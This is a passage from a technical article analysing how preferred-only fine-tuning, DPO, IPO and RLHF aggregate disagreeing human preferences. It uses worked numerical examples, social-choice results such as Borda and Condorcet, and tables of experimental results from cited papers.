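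No filter of this kind can reach a win rate of 100%. It selects from responses the original model already produces, so the two models will sometimes give the same response and tie. If the original model gives everyone's favourite response 30% of the time, a model that always gives it has a win rate of only 85%, counting each tie as half a win. Zhang and Ranganath consider this a basic limitation of preferred-only training, since a method that optimises win rate directly can reach the highest win rate available.

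Adding more candidates also helps less when people's choices are inconsistent. Suppose a model produces A and B equally often and A's Bradley–Terry score is one point higher, so people choose A 73% of the time. Training on choices between two samples raises A's share of the model's outputs from 50% to about 62%. Ferbach and colleagues show that as the number of candidates $K$ grows without limit, the trained model approaches the original multiplied by $e^{r(y)}$ and rescaled, which is the RLHF solution with $\beta = 1$. In this example, adding candidates can't raise A's share above 73% in one round. If everyone ranked A above B, its share would approach 100%.

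### A population that disagrees

Suppose a model produces three responses, A, B and C, equally often. Sixty per cent of people rank them A, C, B, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone labels consistently with their own ranking, so the preferences conflict but there is no label noise.

A random person prefers A to B with probability 0.6, A to C with probability 0.6 and C to B with probability 0.6. The average preference of A is $(0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3$, where the 0.5 comes from comparing A with itself. Doubling each response's average preference and multiplying by its original probability of one-third gives its probability under the trained model.

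| Response | Average preference | Original model | After preferred-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (majority's favourite) | 0.567 | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| B (minority's favourite) | 0.433 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| C (everyone's second choice) | 0.500 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The trained model wins 50.6% of the time against the original. Its win rate is 53.0% with judges from the majority and 47.0% with judges from the minority. The minority is slightly worse off than before training, but its favourite response is still common.

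After preferred-only training, C keeps exactly a third of the probability, even though it is nobody's first choice. If the model represented each group's favourite in proportion to the group's size, it would produce A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. B survives because training has hardly changed the model. The KL divergence from the original is about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for a choice between two responses under a shared ranking.

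If everyone ranked B last, the model would still produce B 11.1% of the time after one round, because the annotator sometimes sees two copies of it. The model produces C a third of the time however the population is split between the two groups. The starting probabilities matter even more. If the original model had produced B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, the trained model would still produce B 76.8% of the time, although a 60% majority ranks it last.

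The groups do count in proportion in a narrower sense. Because the average preference is an average over people, the target is 60% of what the majority's labels alone would produce plus 40% of what the minority's would. But one round on the majority's labels gives only 55.6% A, with 33.3% C and 11.1% B, and the minority's labels give the same figures with A and B swapped. These are weak adjustments in opposite directions, so mixing them leaves something close to the original model.

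The gain falls steeply as disagreement grows. With a unanimous population, the win rate in this example would be 64.8%, a gain of 14.8 percentage points. A 60:40 split reduces every average preference's distance from ½ to a fifth of its unanimous value, and the variance to a twenty-fifth, so the gain shrinks to 0.6 points. At 80:20 the gain would be 5.3 points.

Majority voting on each pair moves the target further towards A. With five voters, the target becomes 41.4% A, 25.2% B and 33.3% C, and with a very large panel it is the same as the target for a unanimous population.

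Sampling more candidates can have opposite effects on the minority, depending on who chooses among them. The next table compares what happens when a random person picks their favourite of four samples with what happens when the developer picks the one with the highest average preference, as a reward model trained on everyone's labels might do.

| Selection | A | B | C | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
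|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random person picks from two | 37.8% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| A random person picks from four | 48.6% | 32.8% | 18.5% | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| Highest average preference of four | 80.2% | 1.2% | 18.5% | 76.3% | 23.7% |

As the number of candidates grows, personal choices lead to 60% A and 40% B, which represents favourites proportionally, while selection by a shared score leads to A every time. The 60:40 mixture isn't obviously better for the minority than the original model. Minority judges would see their favourite more often, but they would also see their least favourite 60% of the time, and their win rate would be 43.3%.

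The trained model would be the same if everyone ranked the responses A, C, B and 40% of the labels on pairs of different responses were wrong. Every user would then share the majority's ranking, so the true win rate would be 53.0% for everyone. A developer who estimated the win rate from equally noisy labels would still get 50.6%.

Random errors of this kind move the target towards the original model. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of labels flip, the target is a mixture with weight $1 - 2\epsilon$ on the error-free target and $2\epsilon$ on the original. At 40% noise, the original makes up four-fifths of the mixture, so preferred-only training loses most of its benefit. If both responses came from the model itself, though, the errors don't teach it anything it didn't already do.

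### When the responses come from other models

The target changes completely when the responses come from models other than the one in training. Zhang and Ranganath also consider pairs with two different sources. If one response comes from model $p$ and the other from model $q$, the distribution of preferred responses is

$$p^*(y) = p(y)\,P(y \text{ beats a sample from } q) + q(y)\,P(y \text{ beats a sample from } p)$$

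This formula doesn't include the model being trained. The model learns to imitate the winning responses from $p$ and $q$, whether or not they are better than its own. If $p$ wins 90% of the comparisons, 90% of the targets come from $p$, but the labels don't measure how either response would compare with one from the trained model. The trained model's win rate over the starting model can now be well above two-thirds or well below one-half.

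Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested fine-tuning on weak preferred responses alone. They took UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset with responses from many models, and removed the responses from models with chat ratings near or above that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model. They then trained a larger and stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the preferred responses that remained. Its average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills fell from 63.9 to 56.1. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an automated judge to compare chat responses, fell from 24.9 to 8.9. The preferred responses were still better than the rejected ones, and DPO on the same pairs slightly improved the model.

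The same researchers ran a more controlled test with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 headings per response. This fell to 4.4 after training on responses with three headings, and to 2.9 after training on responses with two. Both results are consistent with the model partly imitating the training responses. Training on responses with nine headings raised the average to 24.6, which imitation alone doesn't explain. The formula describes where training should end if the model learns the target distribution exactly, but a real model can overshoot if it learns a feature such as "use many headings" and applies it too freely.

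The quality of the source also mattered for reasoning tasks. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nvidia's Nemotron-8B on solutions to mathematics problems. One pass through solutions from the weaker s1-7B made it worse at mathematics, while one pass through correct solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 made it better. The s1-7B solutions counted as "preferred" only because a smaller model, s1-3B, had written the rejected ones, and no annotator had compared the two sets.

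When the preferred responses come from a stronger model, training on them alone mostly teaches a model to copy the stronger one. Geng and colleagues describe how Tülu 3's developers generated responses with several strong models, had GPT-4o score them, and used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one. A model trained only on those preferred responses could improve a great deal even if the scores were random, because most of the candidates might be better than its own answers. Improvement from training on such data is therefore weak evidence that the preference labels taught the model anything.

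For comparison, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 of its own responses without any selection, and its average score fell by 1.2 points. In theory the training should have changed nothing, since the target was the model itself. Geng and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted. The responses also weren't random samples. The model chose the most likely token at every step, so training on them also pushed it towards a narrower range of answers.

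### When some responses appear in more pairs than others

The original formula assumes that the model's probabilities determine how often each response appears in the data. Developers can easily break this assumption by choosing which responses to compare. A response's share of the training targets is then the number of comparisons it appears in, multiplied by the fraction it wins, divided by the total number of pairs.

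If the same 60:40 population sees only pairs that include C, half comparing it with A and half with B, then C wins 40% of the comparisons with A and 60% of those with B. It therefore supplies half of all the preferred responses, while A supplies 30% and B 20%. C is nobody's first choice, and the people and the model that wrote the responses are the same as before. It becomes the most common target only because it appears twice as often as A or B.

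Which responses become targets also depends on how they are paired. A mediocre response paired only with bad ones will be preferred nearly every time and become a frequent target, while a good response may never become a target if it is paired only with excellent ones. Average preference avoids this problem because every response is compared with the same mix of responses.

Repetition on its own does less damage if it affects all the responses equally. Suppose the developer samples four responses per prompt and forms all six possible pairs, as Zhang and Ranganath do in their experiments, so that each response appears in three pairs. With a clear ranking, the best response is the target three times, the second-best twice, the third-best once and the worst never. Averaged over many sets of four, the target distribution is the same as for independent pairs, and the win rate under a shared ranking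 is still two-thirds. But six targets from four responses contain less information than six targets from the twelve responses in independent pairs, and repeating the best response makes it easier to memorise.

If the developer removes duplicates and keeps one copy of every response that won at least once, the top three of the four each become a target once. The best response loses its extra weight, and the win rate under a shared ranking drops from 66.7% to 60%. Keeping only the best of the four would raise the win rate to 80%.

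## What a model learns from preferred and rejected responses together

With unlimited data, DPO converges to a distribution with a simple formula, so we can compare it with the target of preferred-only training. When β is small, a response preferred by even a modest majority can end up with almost all the probability.

### The optimum with unlimited data

Suppose a model produces A and B equally often and 60% of people prefer A. The DPO loss is lowest when the probability implied by the reward margin $z$ equals the share of labels favouring A, so $\sigma(z) = 0.6$ and $z = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. The margin is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so A becomes $1.5^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as B. The model then produces A 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98.3% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. Training on only the preferred responses would make it produce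 A 55% of the time.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) call the 60:40 output "preference matching" and argue that it is fairer than always generating the majority's choice. DPO matches preferences only if β is 1 and the original model favours neither response.

Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, give the formula for any number of responses:

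$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{s(y')/\beta}}$$

The scores $s$ are the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the data, even if no such scores describe people's preferences exactly. If $n(y, y')$ is the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$, the scores satisfy

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} n(y, y')\,\sigma\big(s(y) - s(y')\big) = \text{number of comparisons that } y \text{ won}$$

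for every response. The fitted model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for each response, but it can be wrong about individual pairs.

A finite solution exists only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. If everyone prefers A to B, the loss keeps falling as the model makes B less likely, whatever the value of β. Disagreement gives β a stable effect. Holliday and colleagues found that 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of rankings in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with about 17 annotators per set, met the condition. A dataset with one labelled pair per prompt cannot meet it on a single prompt, so the formula applies to such data only to the extent that the model pools labels by treating similar prompts alike.

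They also checked the formula by running DPO on three language models with $\beta = 0.1$. For each model, they selected the sets of rankings where the formula predicted a shift of at least 1% of the probability (154 to 199 sets per model) and trained a separate small add-on on each set. The trained probabilities closely matched the predictions. However, they had used pilot runs to choose training settings that agreed with the formula, so the experiment shows that DPO can reach this optimum but is weaker evidence that an ordinary training run does.

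### The divided population

In the earlier example, a model produces A, B and C equally often. The ranking is A, C, B for 60% of people and B, C, A for 40%. If all three pairs appear equally often in the dataset, the scores are about +0.27 for A, −0.27 for B and 0 for C. The table shows the resulting models and their win rates against the original.

| Training | A | B | C | Win rate, everyone | Majority | Minority |
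|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred-only | 37.8% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 50.6% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 42.7% | 24.8% | 32.5% | 51.2% | 56.0% | 44.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 52.1% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 52.3% | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 93.4% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 56.2% | 81.0% | 19.0% |

With $\beta = 1$, DPO has little more effect than preferred-only training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO paper, the model almost stops producing the minority's favourite. The overall win rate barely changes, because the majority's gain and the minority's loss mostly cancel. Even a model that always answered A would win only 56.7% of the time with a mixed panel of judges.

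DPO can also greatly change the original model's response probabilities, which preferred-only training mostly preserves. When the original model produces B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, preferred-only training lowers B only to 76.8%. If the dataset compares independent samples from that model, the DPO optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ produces B about 6% of the time, A 65% and C 29%.

For the same β, IPO favours the preferred responses less strongly than DPO does. Holliday and colleagues show that, when every annotator ranks all the responses and the dataset compares each pair equally often, IPO uses average preference as the score. In the 60:40 example, the average preferences are 0.567 for A, 0.433 for B and 0.5 for C, so their differences are about a quarter as large as those between the DPO scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO would give A a probability of 56%, C 29% and B 15%.

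DPO, like preferred-only training, would produce the same model if everyone ranked the responses A, C, B and 40% of the labels were wrong. The DPO model's true win rate at $\beta = 0.1$ would then be 81% with every judge. The strong push towards A is therefore useful if the minority labels are mistakes, but harmful to a large group if they reflect real preferences.

### Average preference and average utility

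Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry scores fitted to a mixed population rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* to DPO and to alternatives that appear with unequal frequency. When the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same model, the Borda count equals average preference.

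The proof is short. Let $q(y')$ be the frequency with which the dataset draws $y'$ as an alternative. At the optimum, every response satisfies

$$F\big(s(y)\big) = a(y), \qquad F(t) = \sum_{y'} q(y')\,\sigma\big(t - s(y')\big)$$

where $a(y)$ is its average preference. The function $F$ is the same for every response and always increases, so a response with a higher average preference must have a higher score. The score determines how much training multiplies a response's probability. A response with a low score can still be the most common output if the original model strongly favours it.

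Average preference measures how many people prefer a response but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises applicants to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students. A few users need the information badly. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, although mentioning them more would increase the average benefit to users.

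Shirali and colleagues give a numerical example. Nine people in ten slightly prefer response 2, giving it a utility of 1 and response 1 a utility of 0.5. The tenth finds response 2 offensive and gives it −10, but also gives response 1 a utility of 0.5. Response 1 therefore has the higher average utility, 0.5 against −0.1. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with these utilities, response 2 wins 56% of the comparisons. Starting from a model that is equally likely to produce either response, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would lead it to produce the offensive response 92% of the time. Optimising average utility with the same $\beta$ would lead it to do so about 0.2% of the time.

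They also show that DPO can favour a response nobody strongly wants. In their example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest average preference but the lowest average utility. They beat each alternative only 50.3% of the time, so at $\beta = 0.1$ DPO would raise them only from 33% to 36% of the output, whereas optimising average utility would nearly eliminate them.

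Changing the loss function can't solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover how responses rank by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because populations with different average utilities can make the same choices. Training only on preferred responses has the same limitation. Methods that recover more need extra information about the annotators.

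The two rankings agree in some cases, such as when each person's utility for a response equals a shared value plus independent random variation, and that variation has the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Many kinds of annotator error fit this description, so noise can shrink the differences between scores without changing their order. The Pell Grant example doesn't fit, because people's views vary much more about one response than about the other.

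A theorem in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) limits how bad the Borda winner can be. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let $b$ measure how reliably people choose the response with the higher utility for them. With a large electorate, the best response has an average utility at most

$$b\,\frac{1 + e^{-b}}{1 - e^{-b}}$$

times that of the Borda winner. The limit is about 2.2 for $b = 1$ and 5.1 for $b = 5$. The guarantee weakens as people become more consistent, because someone who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how much they prefer it.

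### The choice of comparisons

A response's average preference depends on the alternatives it is compared with, so developers can change the DPO ranking by sampling responses at different rates, even if nobody's opinion changes. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups disagree about responses 1 and 2, and a third response is nobody's favourite. Response 2 has the highest average utility. When the third response makes up 2% of the samples and the other two split the rest equally, DPO ranks response 2 first. At 4%, it ranks response 1 first. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes infinite data.

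To see how common such reversals might be, they estimated utilities from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between alternatives was enough to change the ranking. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With even sampling, the third of four options, between "very likely" and "not at all likely", had the highest Borda count, although it was no political group's first choice and "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Because the utilities were inferred from survey answers rather than from people comparing responses, these results show that the problem is plausible but don't measure how often it affects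 language models.

DPO has an advantage over preferred-only training when some responses appear in more pairs than others. When the 60:40 population compares only A with C and B with C, preferred-only training gives C half the probability. DPO adjusts for how often each response is compared and how strong the responses it is compared with are. It scores A 0.405 above C and B 0.405 below C, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the model produces A 98.3% of the time and C 1.7%.

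The same adjustment can go badly wrong if preferences are cyclic. In the earlier three-way cycle, two-thirds of people hold each preference: A over B, B over C and C over A. If the dataset contains equal numbers of A–B and B–C pairs but no C–A pairs, DPO can fit it perfectly with scores of $\ln 2$ for A, 0 for B and $-\ln 2$ for C. These scores wrongly predict an 80% preference for A over C.

| Training, equal starting probabilities | A | B | C |
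|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred-only | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 0.0001% |

Preferred-only training favours B because B is in every pair and wins half the time. DPO favours A by extrapolating from the other comparisons. Neither method improves on the original model, since the three responses tie on average preference and every mixture of them has a win rate of 50%. But with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO almost eliminates the response that usually beats A.

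A few C–A comparisons would not fix this. If the dataset had one C–A pair for every ten A–B pairs, A would still get 99.4% of the probability at $\beta = 0.1$. With half as many C–A pairs as A–B pairs, A would get 82%. The scores tie and leave the model unchanged only when all three pairs are equally common.

Holliday and colleagues found another way DPO differs from Borda voting. With DPO, adding an annotator who ranks a response first can make that response less likely. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A-C-B, C-A-B and C-B-A, and a fourth ranks them A-B-C. The fitted scores imply odds of about 3.14 to 1 that A beats B before the fourth annotator joins, and 3 to 1 afterwards. The fourth annotator prefers A to B, but also prefers B to C, which had been the strongest response, and this raises B's score more than A's. If the original model almost never produces C, A's probability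 falls.

In one CoVal example with $\beta = 0.1$, adding an annotator who ranked a response first reduced that response's probability from 87% to 27%. Such drops were uncommon. Depending on the model, adding such an annotator could lower the probability of their top-ranked response by at least one percentage point in 1.2% to 1.7% of the 1,320 sets of rankings. Among the sets where one such annotator could change a probability by at least that much in either direction, the share was 14% to 20%.

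### Majorities and single labels

Borda voting can also reject a majority's first choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses that preference training inherits from Borda voting. Suppose 60% of people now rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others 60% to 40% in a head-to-head vote. But B has a higher average preference than A, 0.633 against 0.567, because everyone prefers B to C. With equal starting probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO produces B about 95% of the time.

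Whether this is a failure depends on the developer's aim. B wins 63% of comparisons with the original model, while A would win 57%. A developer who measures win rate against the original model should therefore want B, even though most people would rather have A.

Xiao and colleagues asked why RLHF works well in practice if it can ignore majorities in this way. They attribute this to developers usually collecting only one label per pair. If every possible pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, each comparison has a definite winner. They proved that the fitted reward scores then put a response first if it wins all its comparisons, and that the scores reproduce a full ranking of the responses if the labels are consistent with that ranking.

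This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" in each comparison is one person. In the example above, if a different random person labels each of the three pairs, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its 40% of the time. The other 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle. RLHF will preserve whichever winner the labels produce, but that is more often B than A. A model trained on many similar prompts will also average these labels, which brings back the Borda result for the whole population.

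The theorem doesn't cover datasets that leave some pairs unlabelled, and two other common requirements still fail. When the labels form a cycle, for example, A and B get equal scores even if every available label on that pair favours A. Xiao and colleagues show that developers with several complete rankings per prompt can restore all the majority properties by taking a majority vote on each pair before training. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat. It would put A first here, but it would also remove the minority's preferences from the labels.

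### Training before the optimum

Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. For one pair, each step of gradient descent moves the model in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest. The weight $\sigma(-z)$ starts at one half, shrinks as the model comes to agree with the label, and grows if the model moves towards disagreement.

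Suppose 60 labels prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. At first all labels have equal weight, so 40 on each side cancel and the remaining 20 move the model towards A. At the optimum, each majority label has a weight of 0.4 and each minority label 0.6, so the two sides balance. Any labelling errors on the minority side get the same extra weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model's probability ratio of A to B has to grow almost 58-fold to reach this balance, so a short training run may stop well before then.

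The loss depends on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, not on their sum. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) study a model that initially gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If these fall to 0.2 and 0.01, the ratio rises from 4 to 20 and the loss goes down, although the preferred response is now half as likely. The probability of all other responses has risen from 50% to 79%, without any label to indicate whether any of them is good.

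Cho and colleagues attribute this pattern to the influence of the rejected response. The slope of the loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. In their example, the slope for the rejected response is therefore four times as steep at the start. It grows without limit as the rejected response becomes less likely, so reducing an already small probability can lower the loss more than raising a larger one by the same amount. In real training, they also observed a fall in both probabilities and a shift towards responses outside the dataset.

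Besides the slope, shared parameters help explain why the preferred response becomes less likely. A language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so an update that makes one answer less likely can do the same to others with similar wording, including the preferred one. If the model had a separate adjustable number for every response, a gradient step on one pair would raise the number for the preferred response, lower the number for the rejected one and leave the rest unchanged, so the preferred response would always become more likely.

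Conflicting labels can limit this effect. If a dataset has labels in both directions on the same pair, the loss eventually increases as one response becomes much less likely than the other. With only one label, a larger margin always lowers the loss. Even with balanced labels, both responses can become less likely, because their probabilities can fall together without changing the margin.

Some developers add the preferred-only loss to DPO to keep the probability of the preferred response from falling. Cho and colleagues point out that with common settings (a weight of 1 on the added loss and $\beta = 0.1$), the added loss pushes that probability up at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. The combination may then behave much more like preferred-only training than its name suggests.

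The influence of the rejected response also changes during training. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the DPO update into its preferred and rejected parts and measured whether each moved the model towards the responses it would give at the end of training. On new prompts from the training dataset, the preferred part accounted for most of this movement. On prompts from a different dataset, the preferred part at first moved the model towards its final responses while the rejected part moved it away, and later this reversed. This is evidence against the rejected response dominating throughout training. It doesn't show that either part improved the responses, because the measure only tracks movement towards the final model's own answers.

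### Majority and minority margins

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tracked what happens to minority opinions during DPO. They used GPT-3.5 to write a response expressing each possible answer to survey questions about global issues. In each country's dataset, the preferred responses followed the national distribution of opinion, and the rejected ones expressed randomly chosen answers. They trained two small language models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, first on the preferred responses and then with DPO.

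The reward margin rose on test pairs whose preferred response expressed the most common opinion. On pairs whose preferred response expressed the least common opinion, it was negative and kept falling. Some of this is unavoidable, because when two people label the same pair in opposite ways, the margin for one label is the negative of the margin for the other, and no model can have a positive margin on both. A negative margin on the minority's pairs shows which side the model has moved towards, but it doesn't measure how often the model still expresses the minority's view.

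Yao and colleagues measured that separately, using the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution of opinions and the country's. The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical.

| Country | GPT-2 Large, preferred-only | GPT-2 Large, DPO | Pythia-2.8B, preferred-only | Pythia-2.8B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.122 | 0.352 |
| Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.126 | 0.328 |
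| South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.137 | 0.386 |

DPO moved both models further from public opinion in every country, as the formula for its optimum predicts. If the preferred answers follow the population's shares $p$ and the rejected ones are equally likely to be any other answer, the Bradley–Terry score of an answer is $\log p$ plus a constant. A reference model that has already learned these shares would therefore end up with probabilities proportional to $p^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$. In one question, about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of people chose the most common answer. DPO would raise that answer's share to about 81% with $\beta = 1$ and to more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$.

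The way the researchers built the data also favours preferred-only training in this comparison. They chose the preferred responses to match public opinion, so a model could match it by imitating them. Choices between pairs of responses sampled from a model would not usually produce a set of preferred responses that matches public opinion.

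## Experiments comparing the two kinds of training

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they used preferred-only training as a baseline. With GPT-4 judging summaries of Reddit posts, this baseline did not significantly improve on the starting model, while DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time. Later experiments have had mixed results, which depend largely on who or what wrote the preferred responses and on whether training gets near the optimum the theory describes.

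### Predicted and measured win rates

Zhang and Ranganath tested how close real training comes to the predicted win rates. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on responses from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and separately on HH-RLHF. For each dataset they trained a judge model on the preferences and replaced the human labels with the judge's. They used the same judge to measure win rates afterwards, so the labels and the evaluation shared one standard of what counts as better.

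On OpenAssistant, preferred-only training reached about the win rate that the variance formula predicts. DPO also matched its predicted win rate when β was large but fell short when β was small. RLHF fell well short. The table gives RLHF's win rates over the starting model, first with a learned reward model and then with the judge's preference probabilities in place of the learned scores.

| RLHF setting | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
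|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, learned reward model | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 58.5% |
| OpenAssistant, judge's own probabilities | 49.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 46.2% |
| HH-RLHF, learned reward model | 70.5% | 63.9% | 69.4% | 54.6% |

The measured win rates rise and fall as β gets smaller, although in theory they should only rise. RLHF's best result on OpenAssistant is 66.7%, which is no better than the ceiling for one round of preferred-only training under ideal conditions. Errors in the reward model don't explain the shortfall, since the exact preferences gave worse results than the learned ones.

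Zhang and Ranganath attribute these results to differences in optimisation, because across all the variants they tried, runs with a better training loss tended to have higher win rates, while β had no clear relationship with win rate. They conclude that RLHF has the best optimum but is the hardest to optimise, and that preferred-only training has the worst optimum but is the easiest. They recommend repeating RLHF runs with different random seeds and choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate, because the DPO loss can improve while the win rate falls. The evidence comes from one small model and one standard reinforcement-learning implementation, so better-tuned RLHF might do much better.

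### The quality of preferred and rejected responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the two responses separately. They started from the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, gathered five responses to each prompt in Open Assistant 2 and UltraFeedback, and ranked them using a reward model's scores. They then ran DPO on different combinations and measured the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

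| Preferred / rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response moved the score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the preferred one moved it by 10.7. In another test, keeping the preferred responses and swapping the rejected ones to widen the quality gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

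Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred responses matters most, but where the rejected responses come from may matter more than how bad they are. When they mixed in rejected responses from the model itself, at a tenth of the data, the UltraFeedback score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

Sampling rejected responses from the model also leads to a case in which DPO nearly turns into preferred-only training. In this version of online DPO, the preferred responses stay fixed and the current model generates a fresh rejected response at each step. If β is small, the weight $\sigma(-z)$ in the DPO update stays close to one half, so the average update is roughly

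$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_l \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The second average is exactly zero. A model's probabilities always sum to one, so the pushes to raise each response's log-probability cancel out when weighted by how often the model produces that response. This leaves the update for preferred-only training. Pan and colleagues show that the next term is a weak pull towards the reference model.

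The cancellation happens only if the rejected response is a fair sample from the current model. In ordinary preference data, the rejected response has lost a comparison, so it is worse than a typical sample, and it may come from a different model.

To test the prediction, the researchers compared online DPO with supervised training on the same best responses. In the next table, the last row for each dataset shows results for ordinary DPO, with those responses as preferred and the worst responses as rejected. MMLU tests general knowledge, IFEval tests instruction-following and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

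| Data and training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, preferred-only | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback, online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Open Assistant 2, preferred-only | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2, online DPO | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
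| Open Assistant 2, ordinary DPO | 20.9 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 48.4 | 78.4 |

Online DPO and preferred-only training gave similar results, as predicted. Ordinary DPO did better than preferred-only training on nine of the ten scores, by as much as 5.1 points. So the rejected responses helped, even though making them worse had little effect. A developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on better preferred responses, but these results don't justify throwing the rejected ones away.

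Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2 came without any rejected responses. Training on only the preferred responses in UltraFeedback raised the score from 12.7 to 35.8. These responses were the best of several that other models had written, and one would expect this kind of gain from copying stronger sources.

### Code with automatic labels

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) show the advantage of good examples even more clearly in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*. They trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on programming problems from APPS, a public benchmark, and compared preferred-only training, DPO, and preferred-only training followed by DPO. They measured correctness as the share of 500 test problems on which at least one of five attempts passed every test.

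| Model | Before | Preferred-only | DPO | Preferred-only, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.6% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9.4% | 14.8% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8% | 22.0% | 18.6% | 22.0% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 16.0% | 22.0% | 18.2% | 20.6% |
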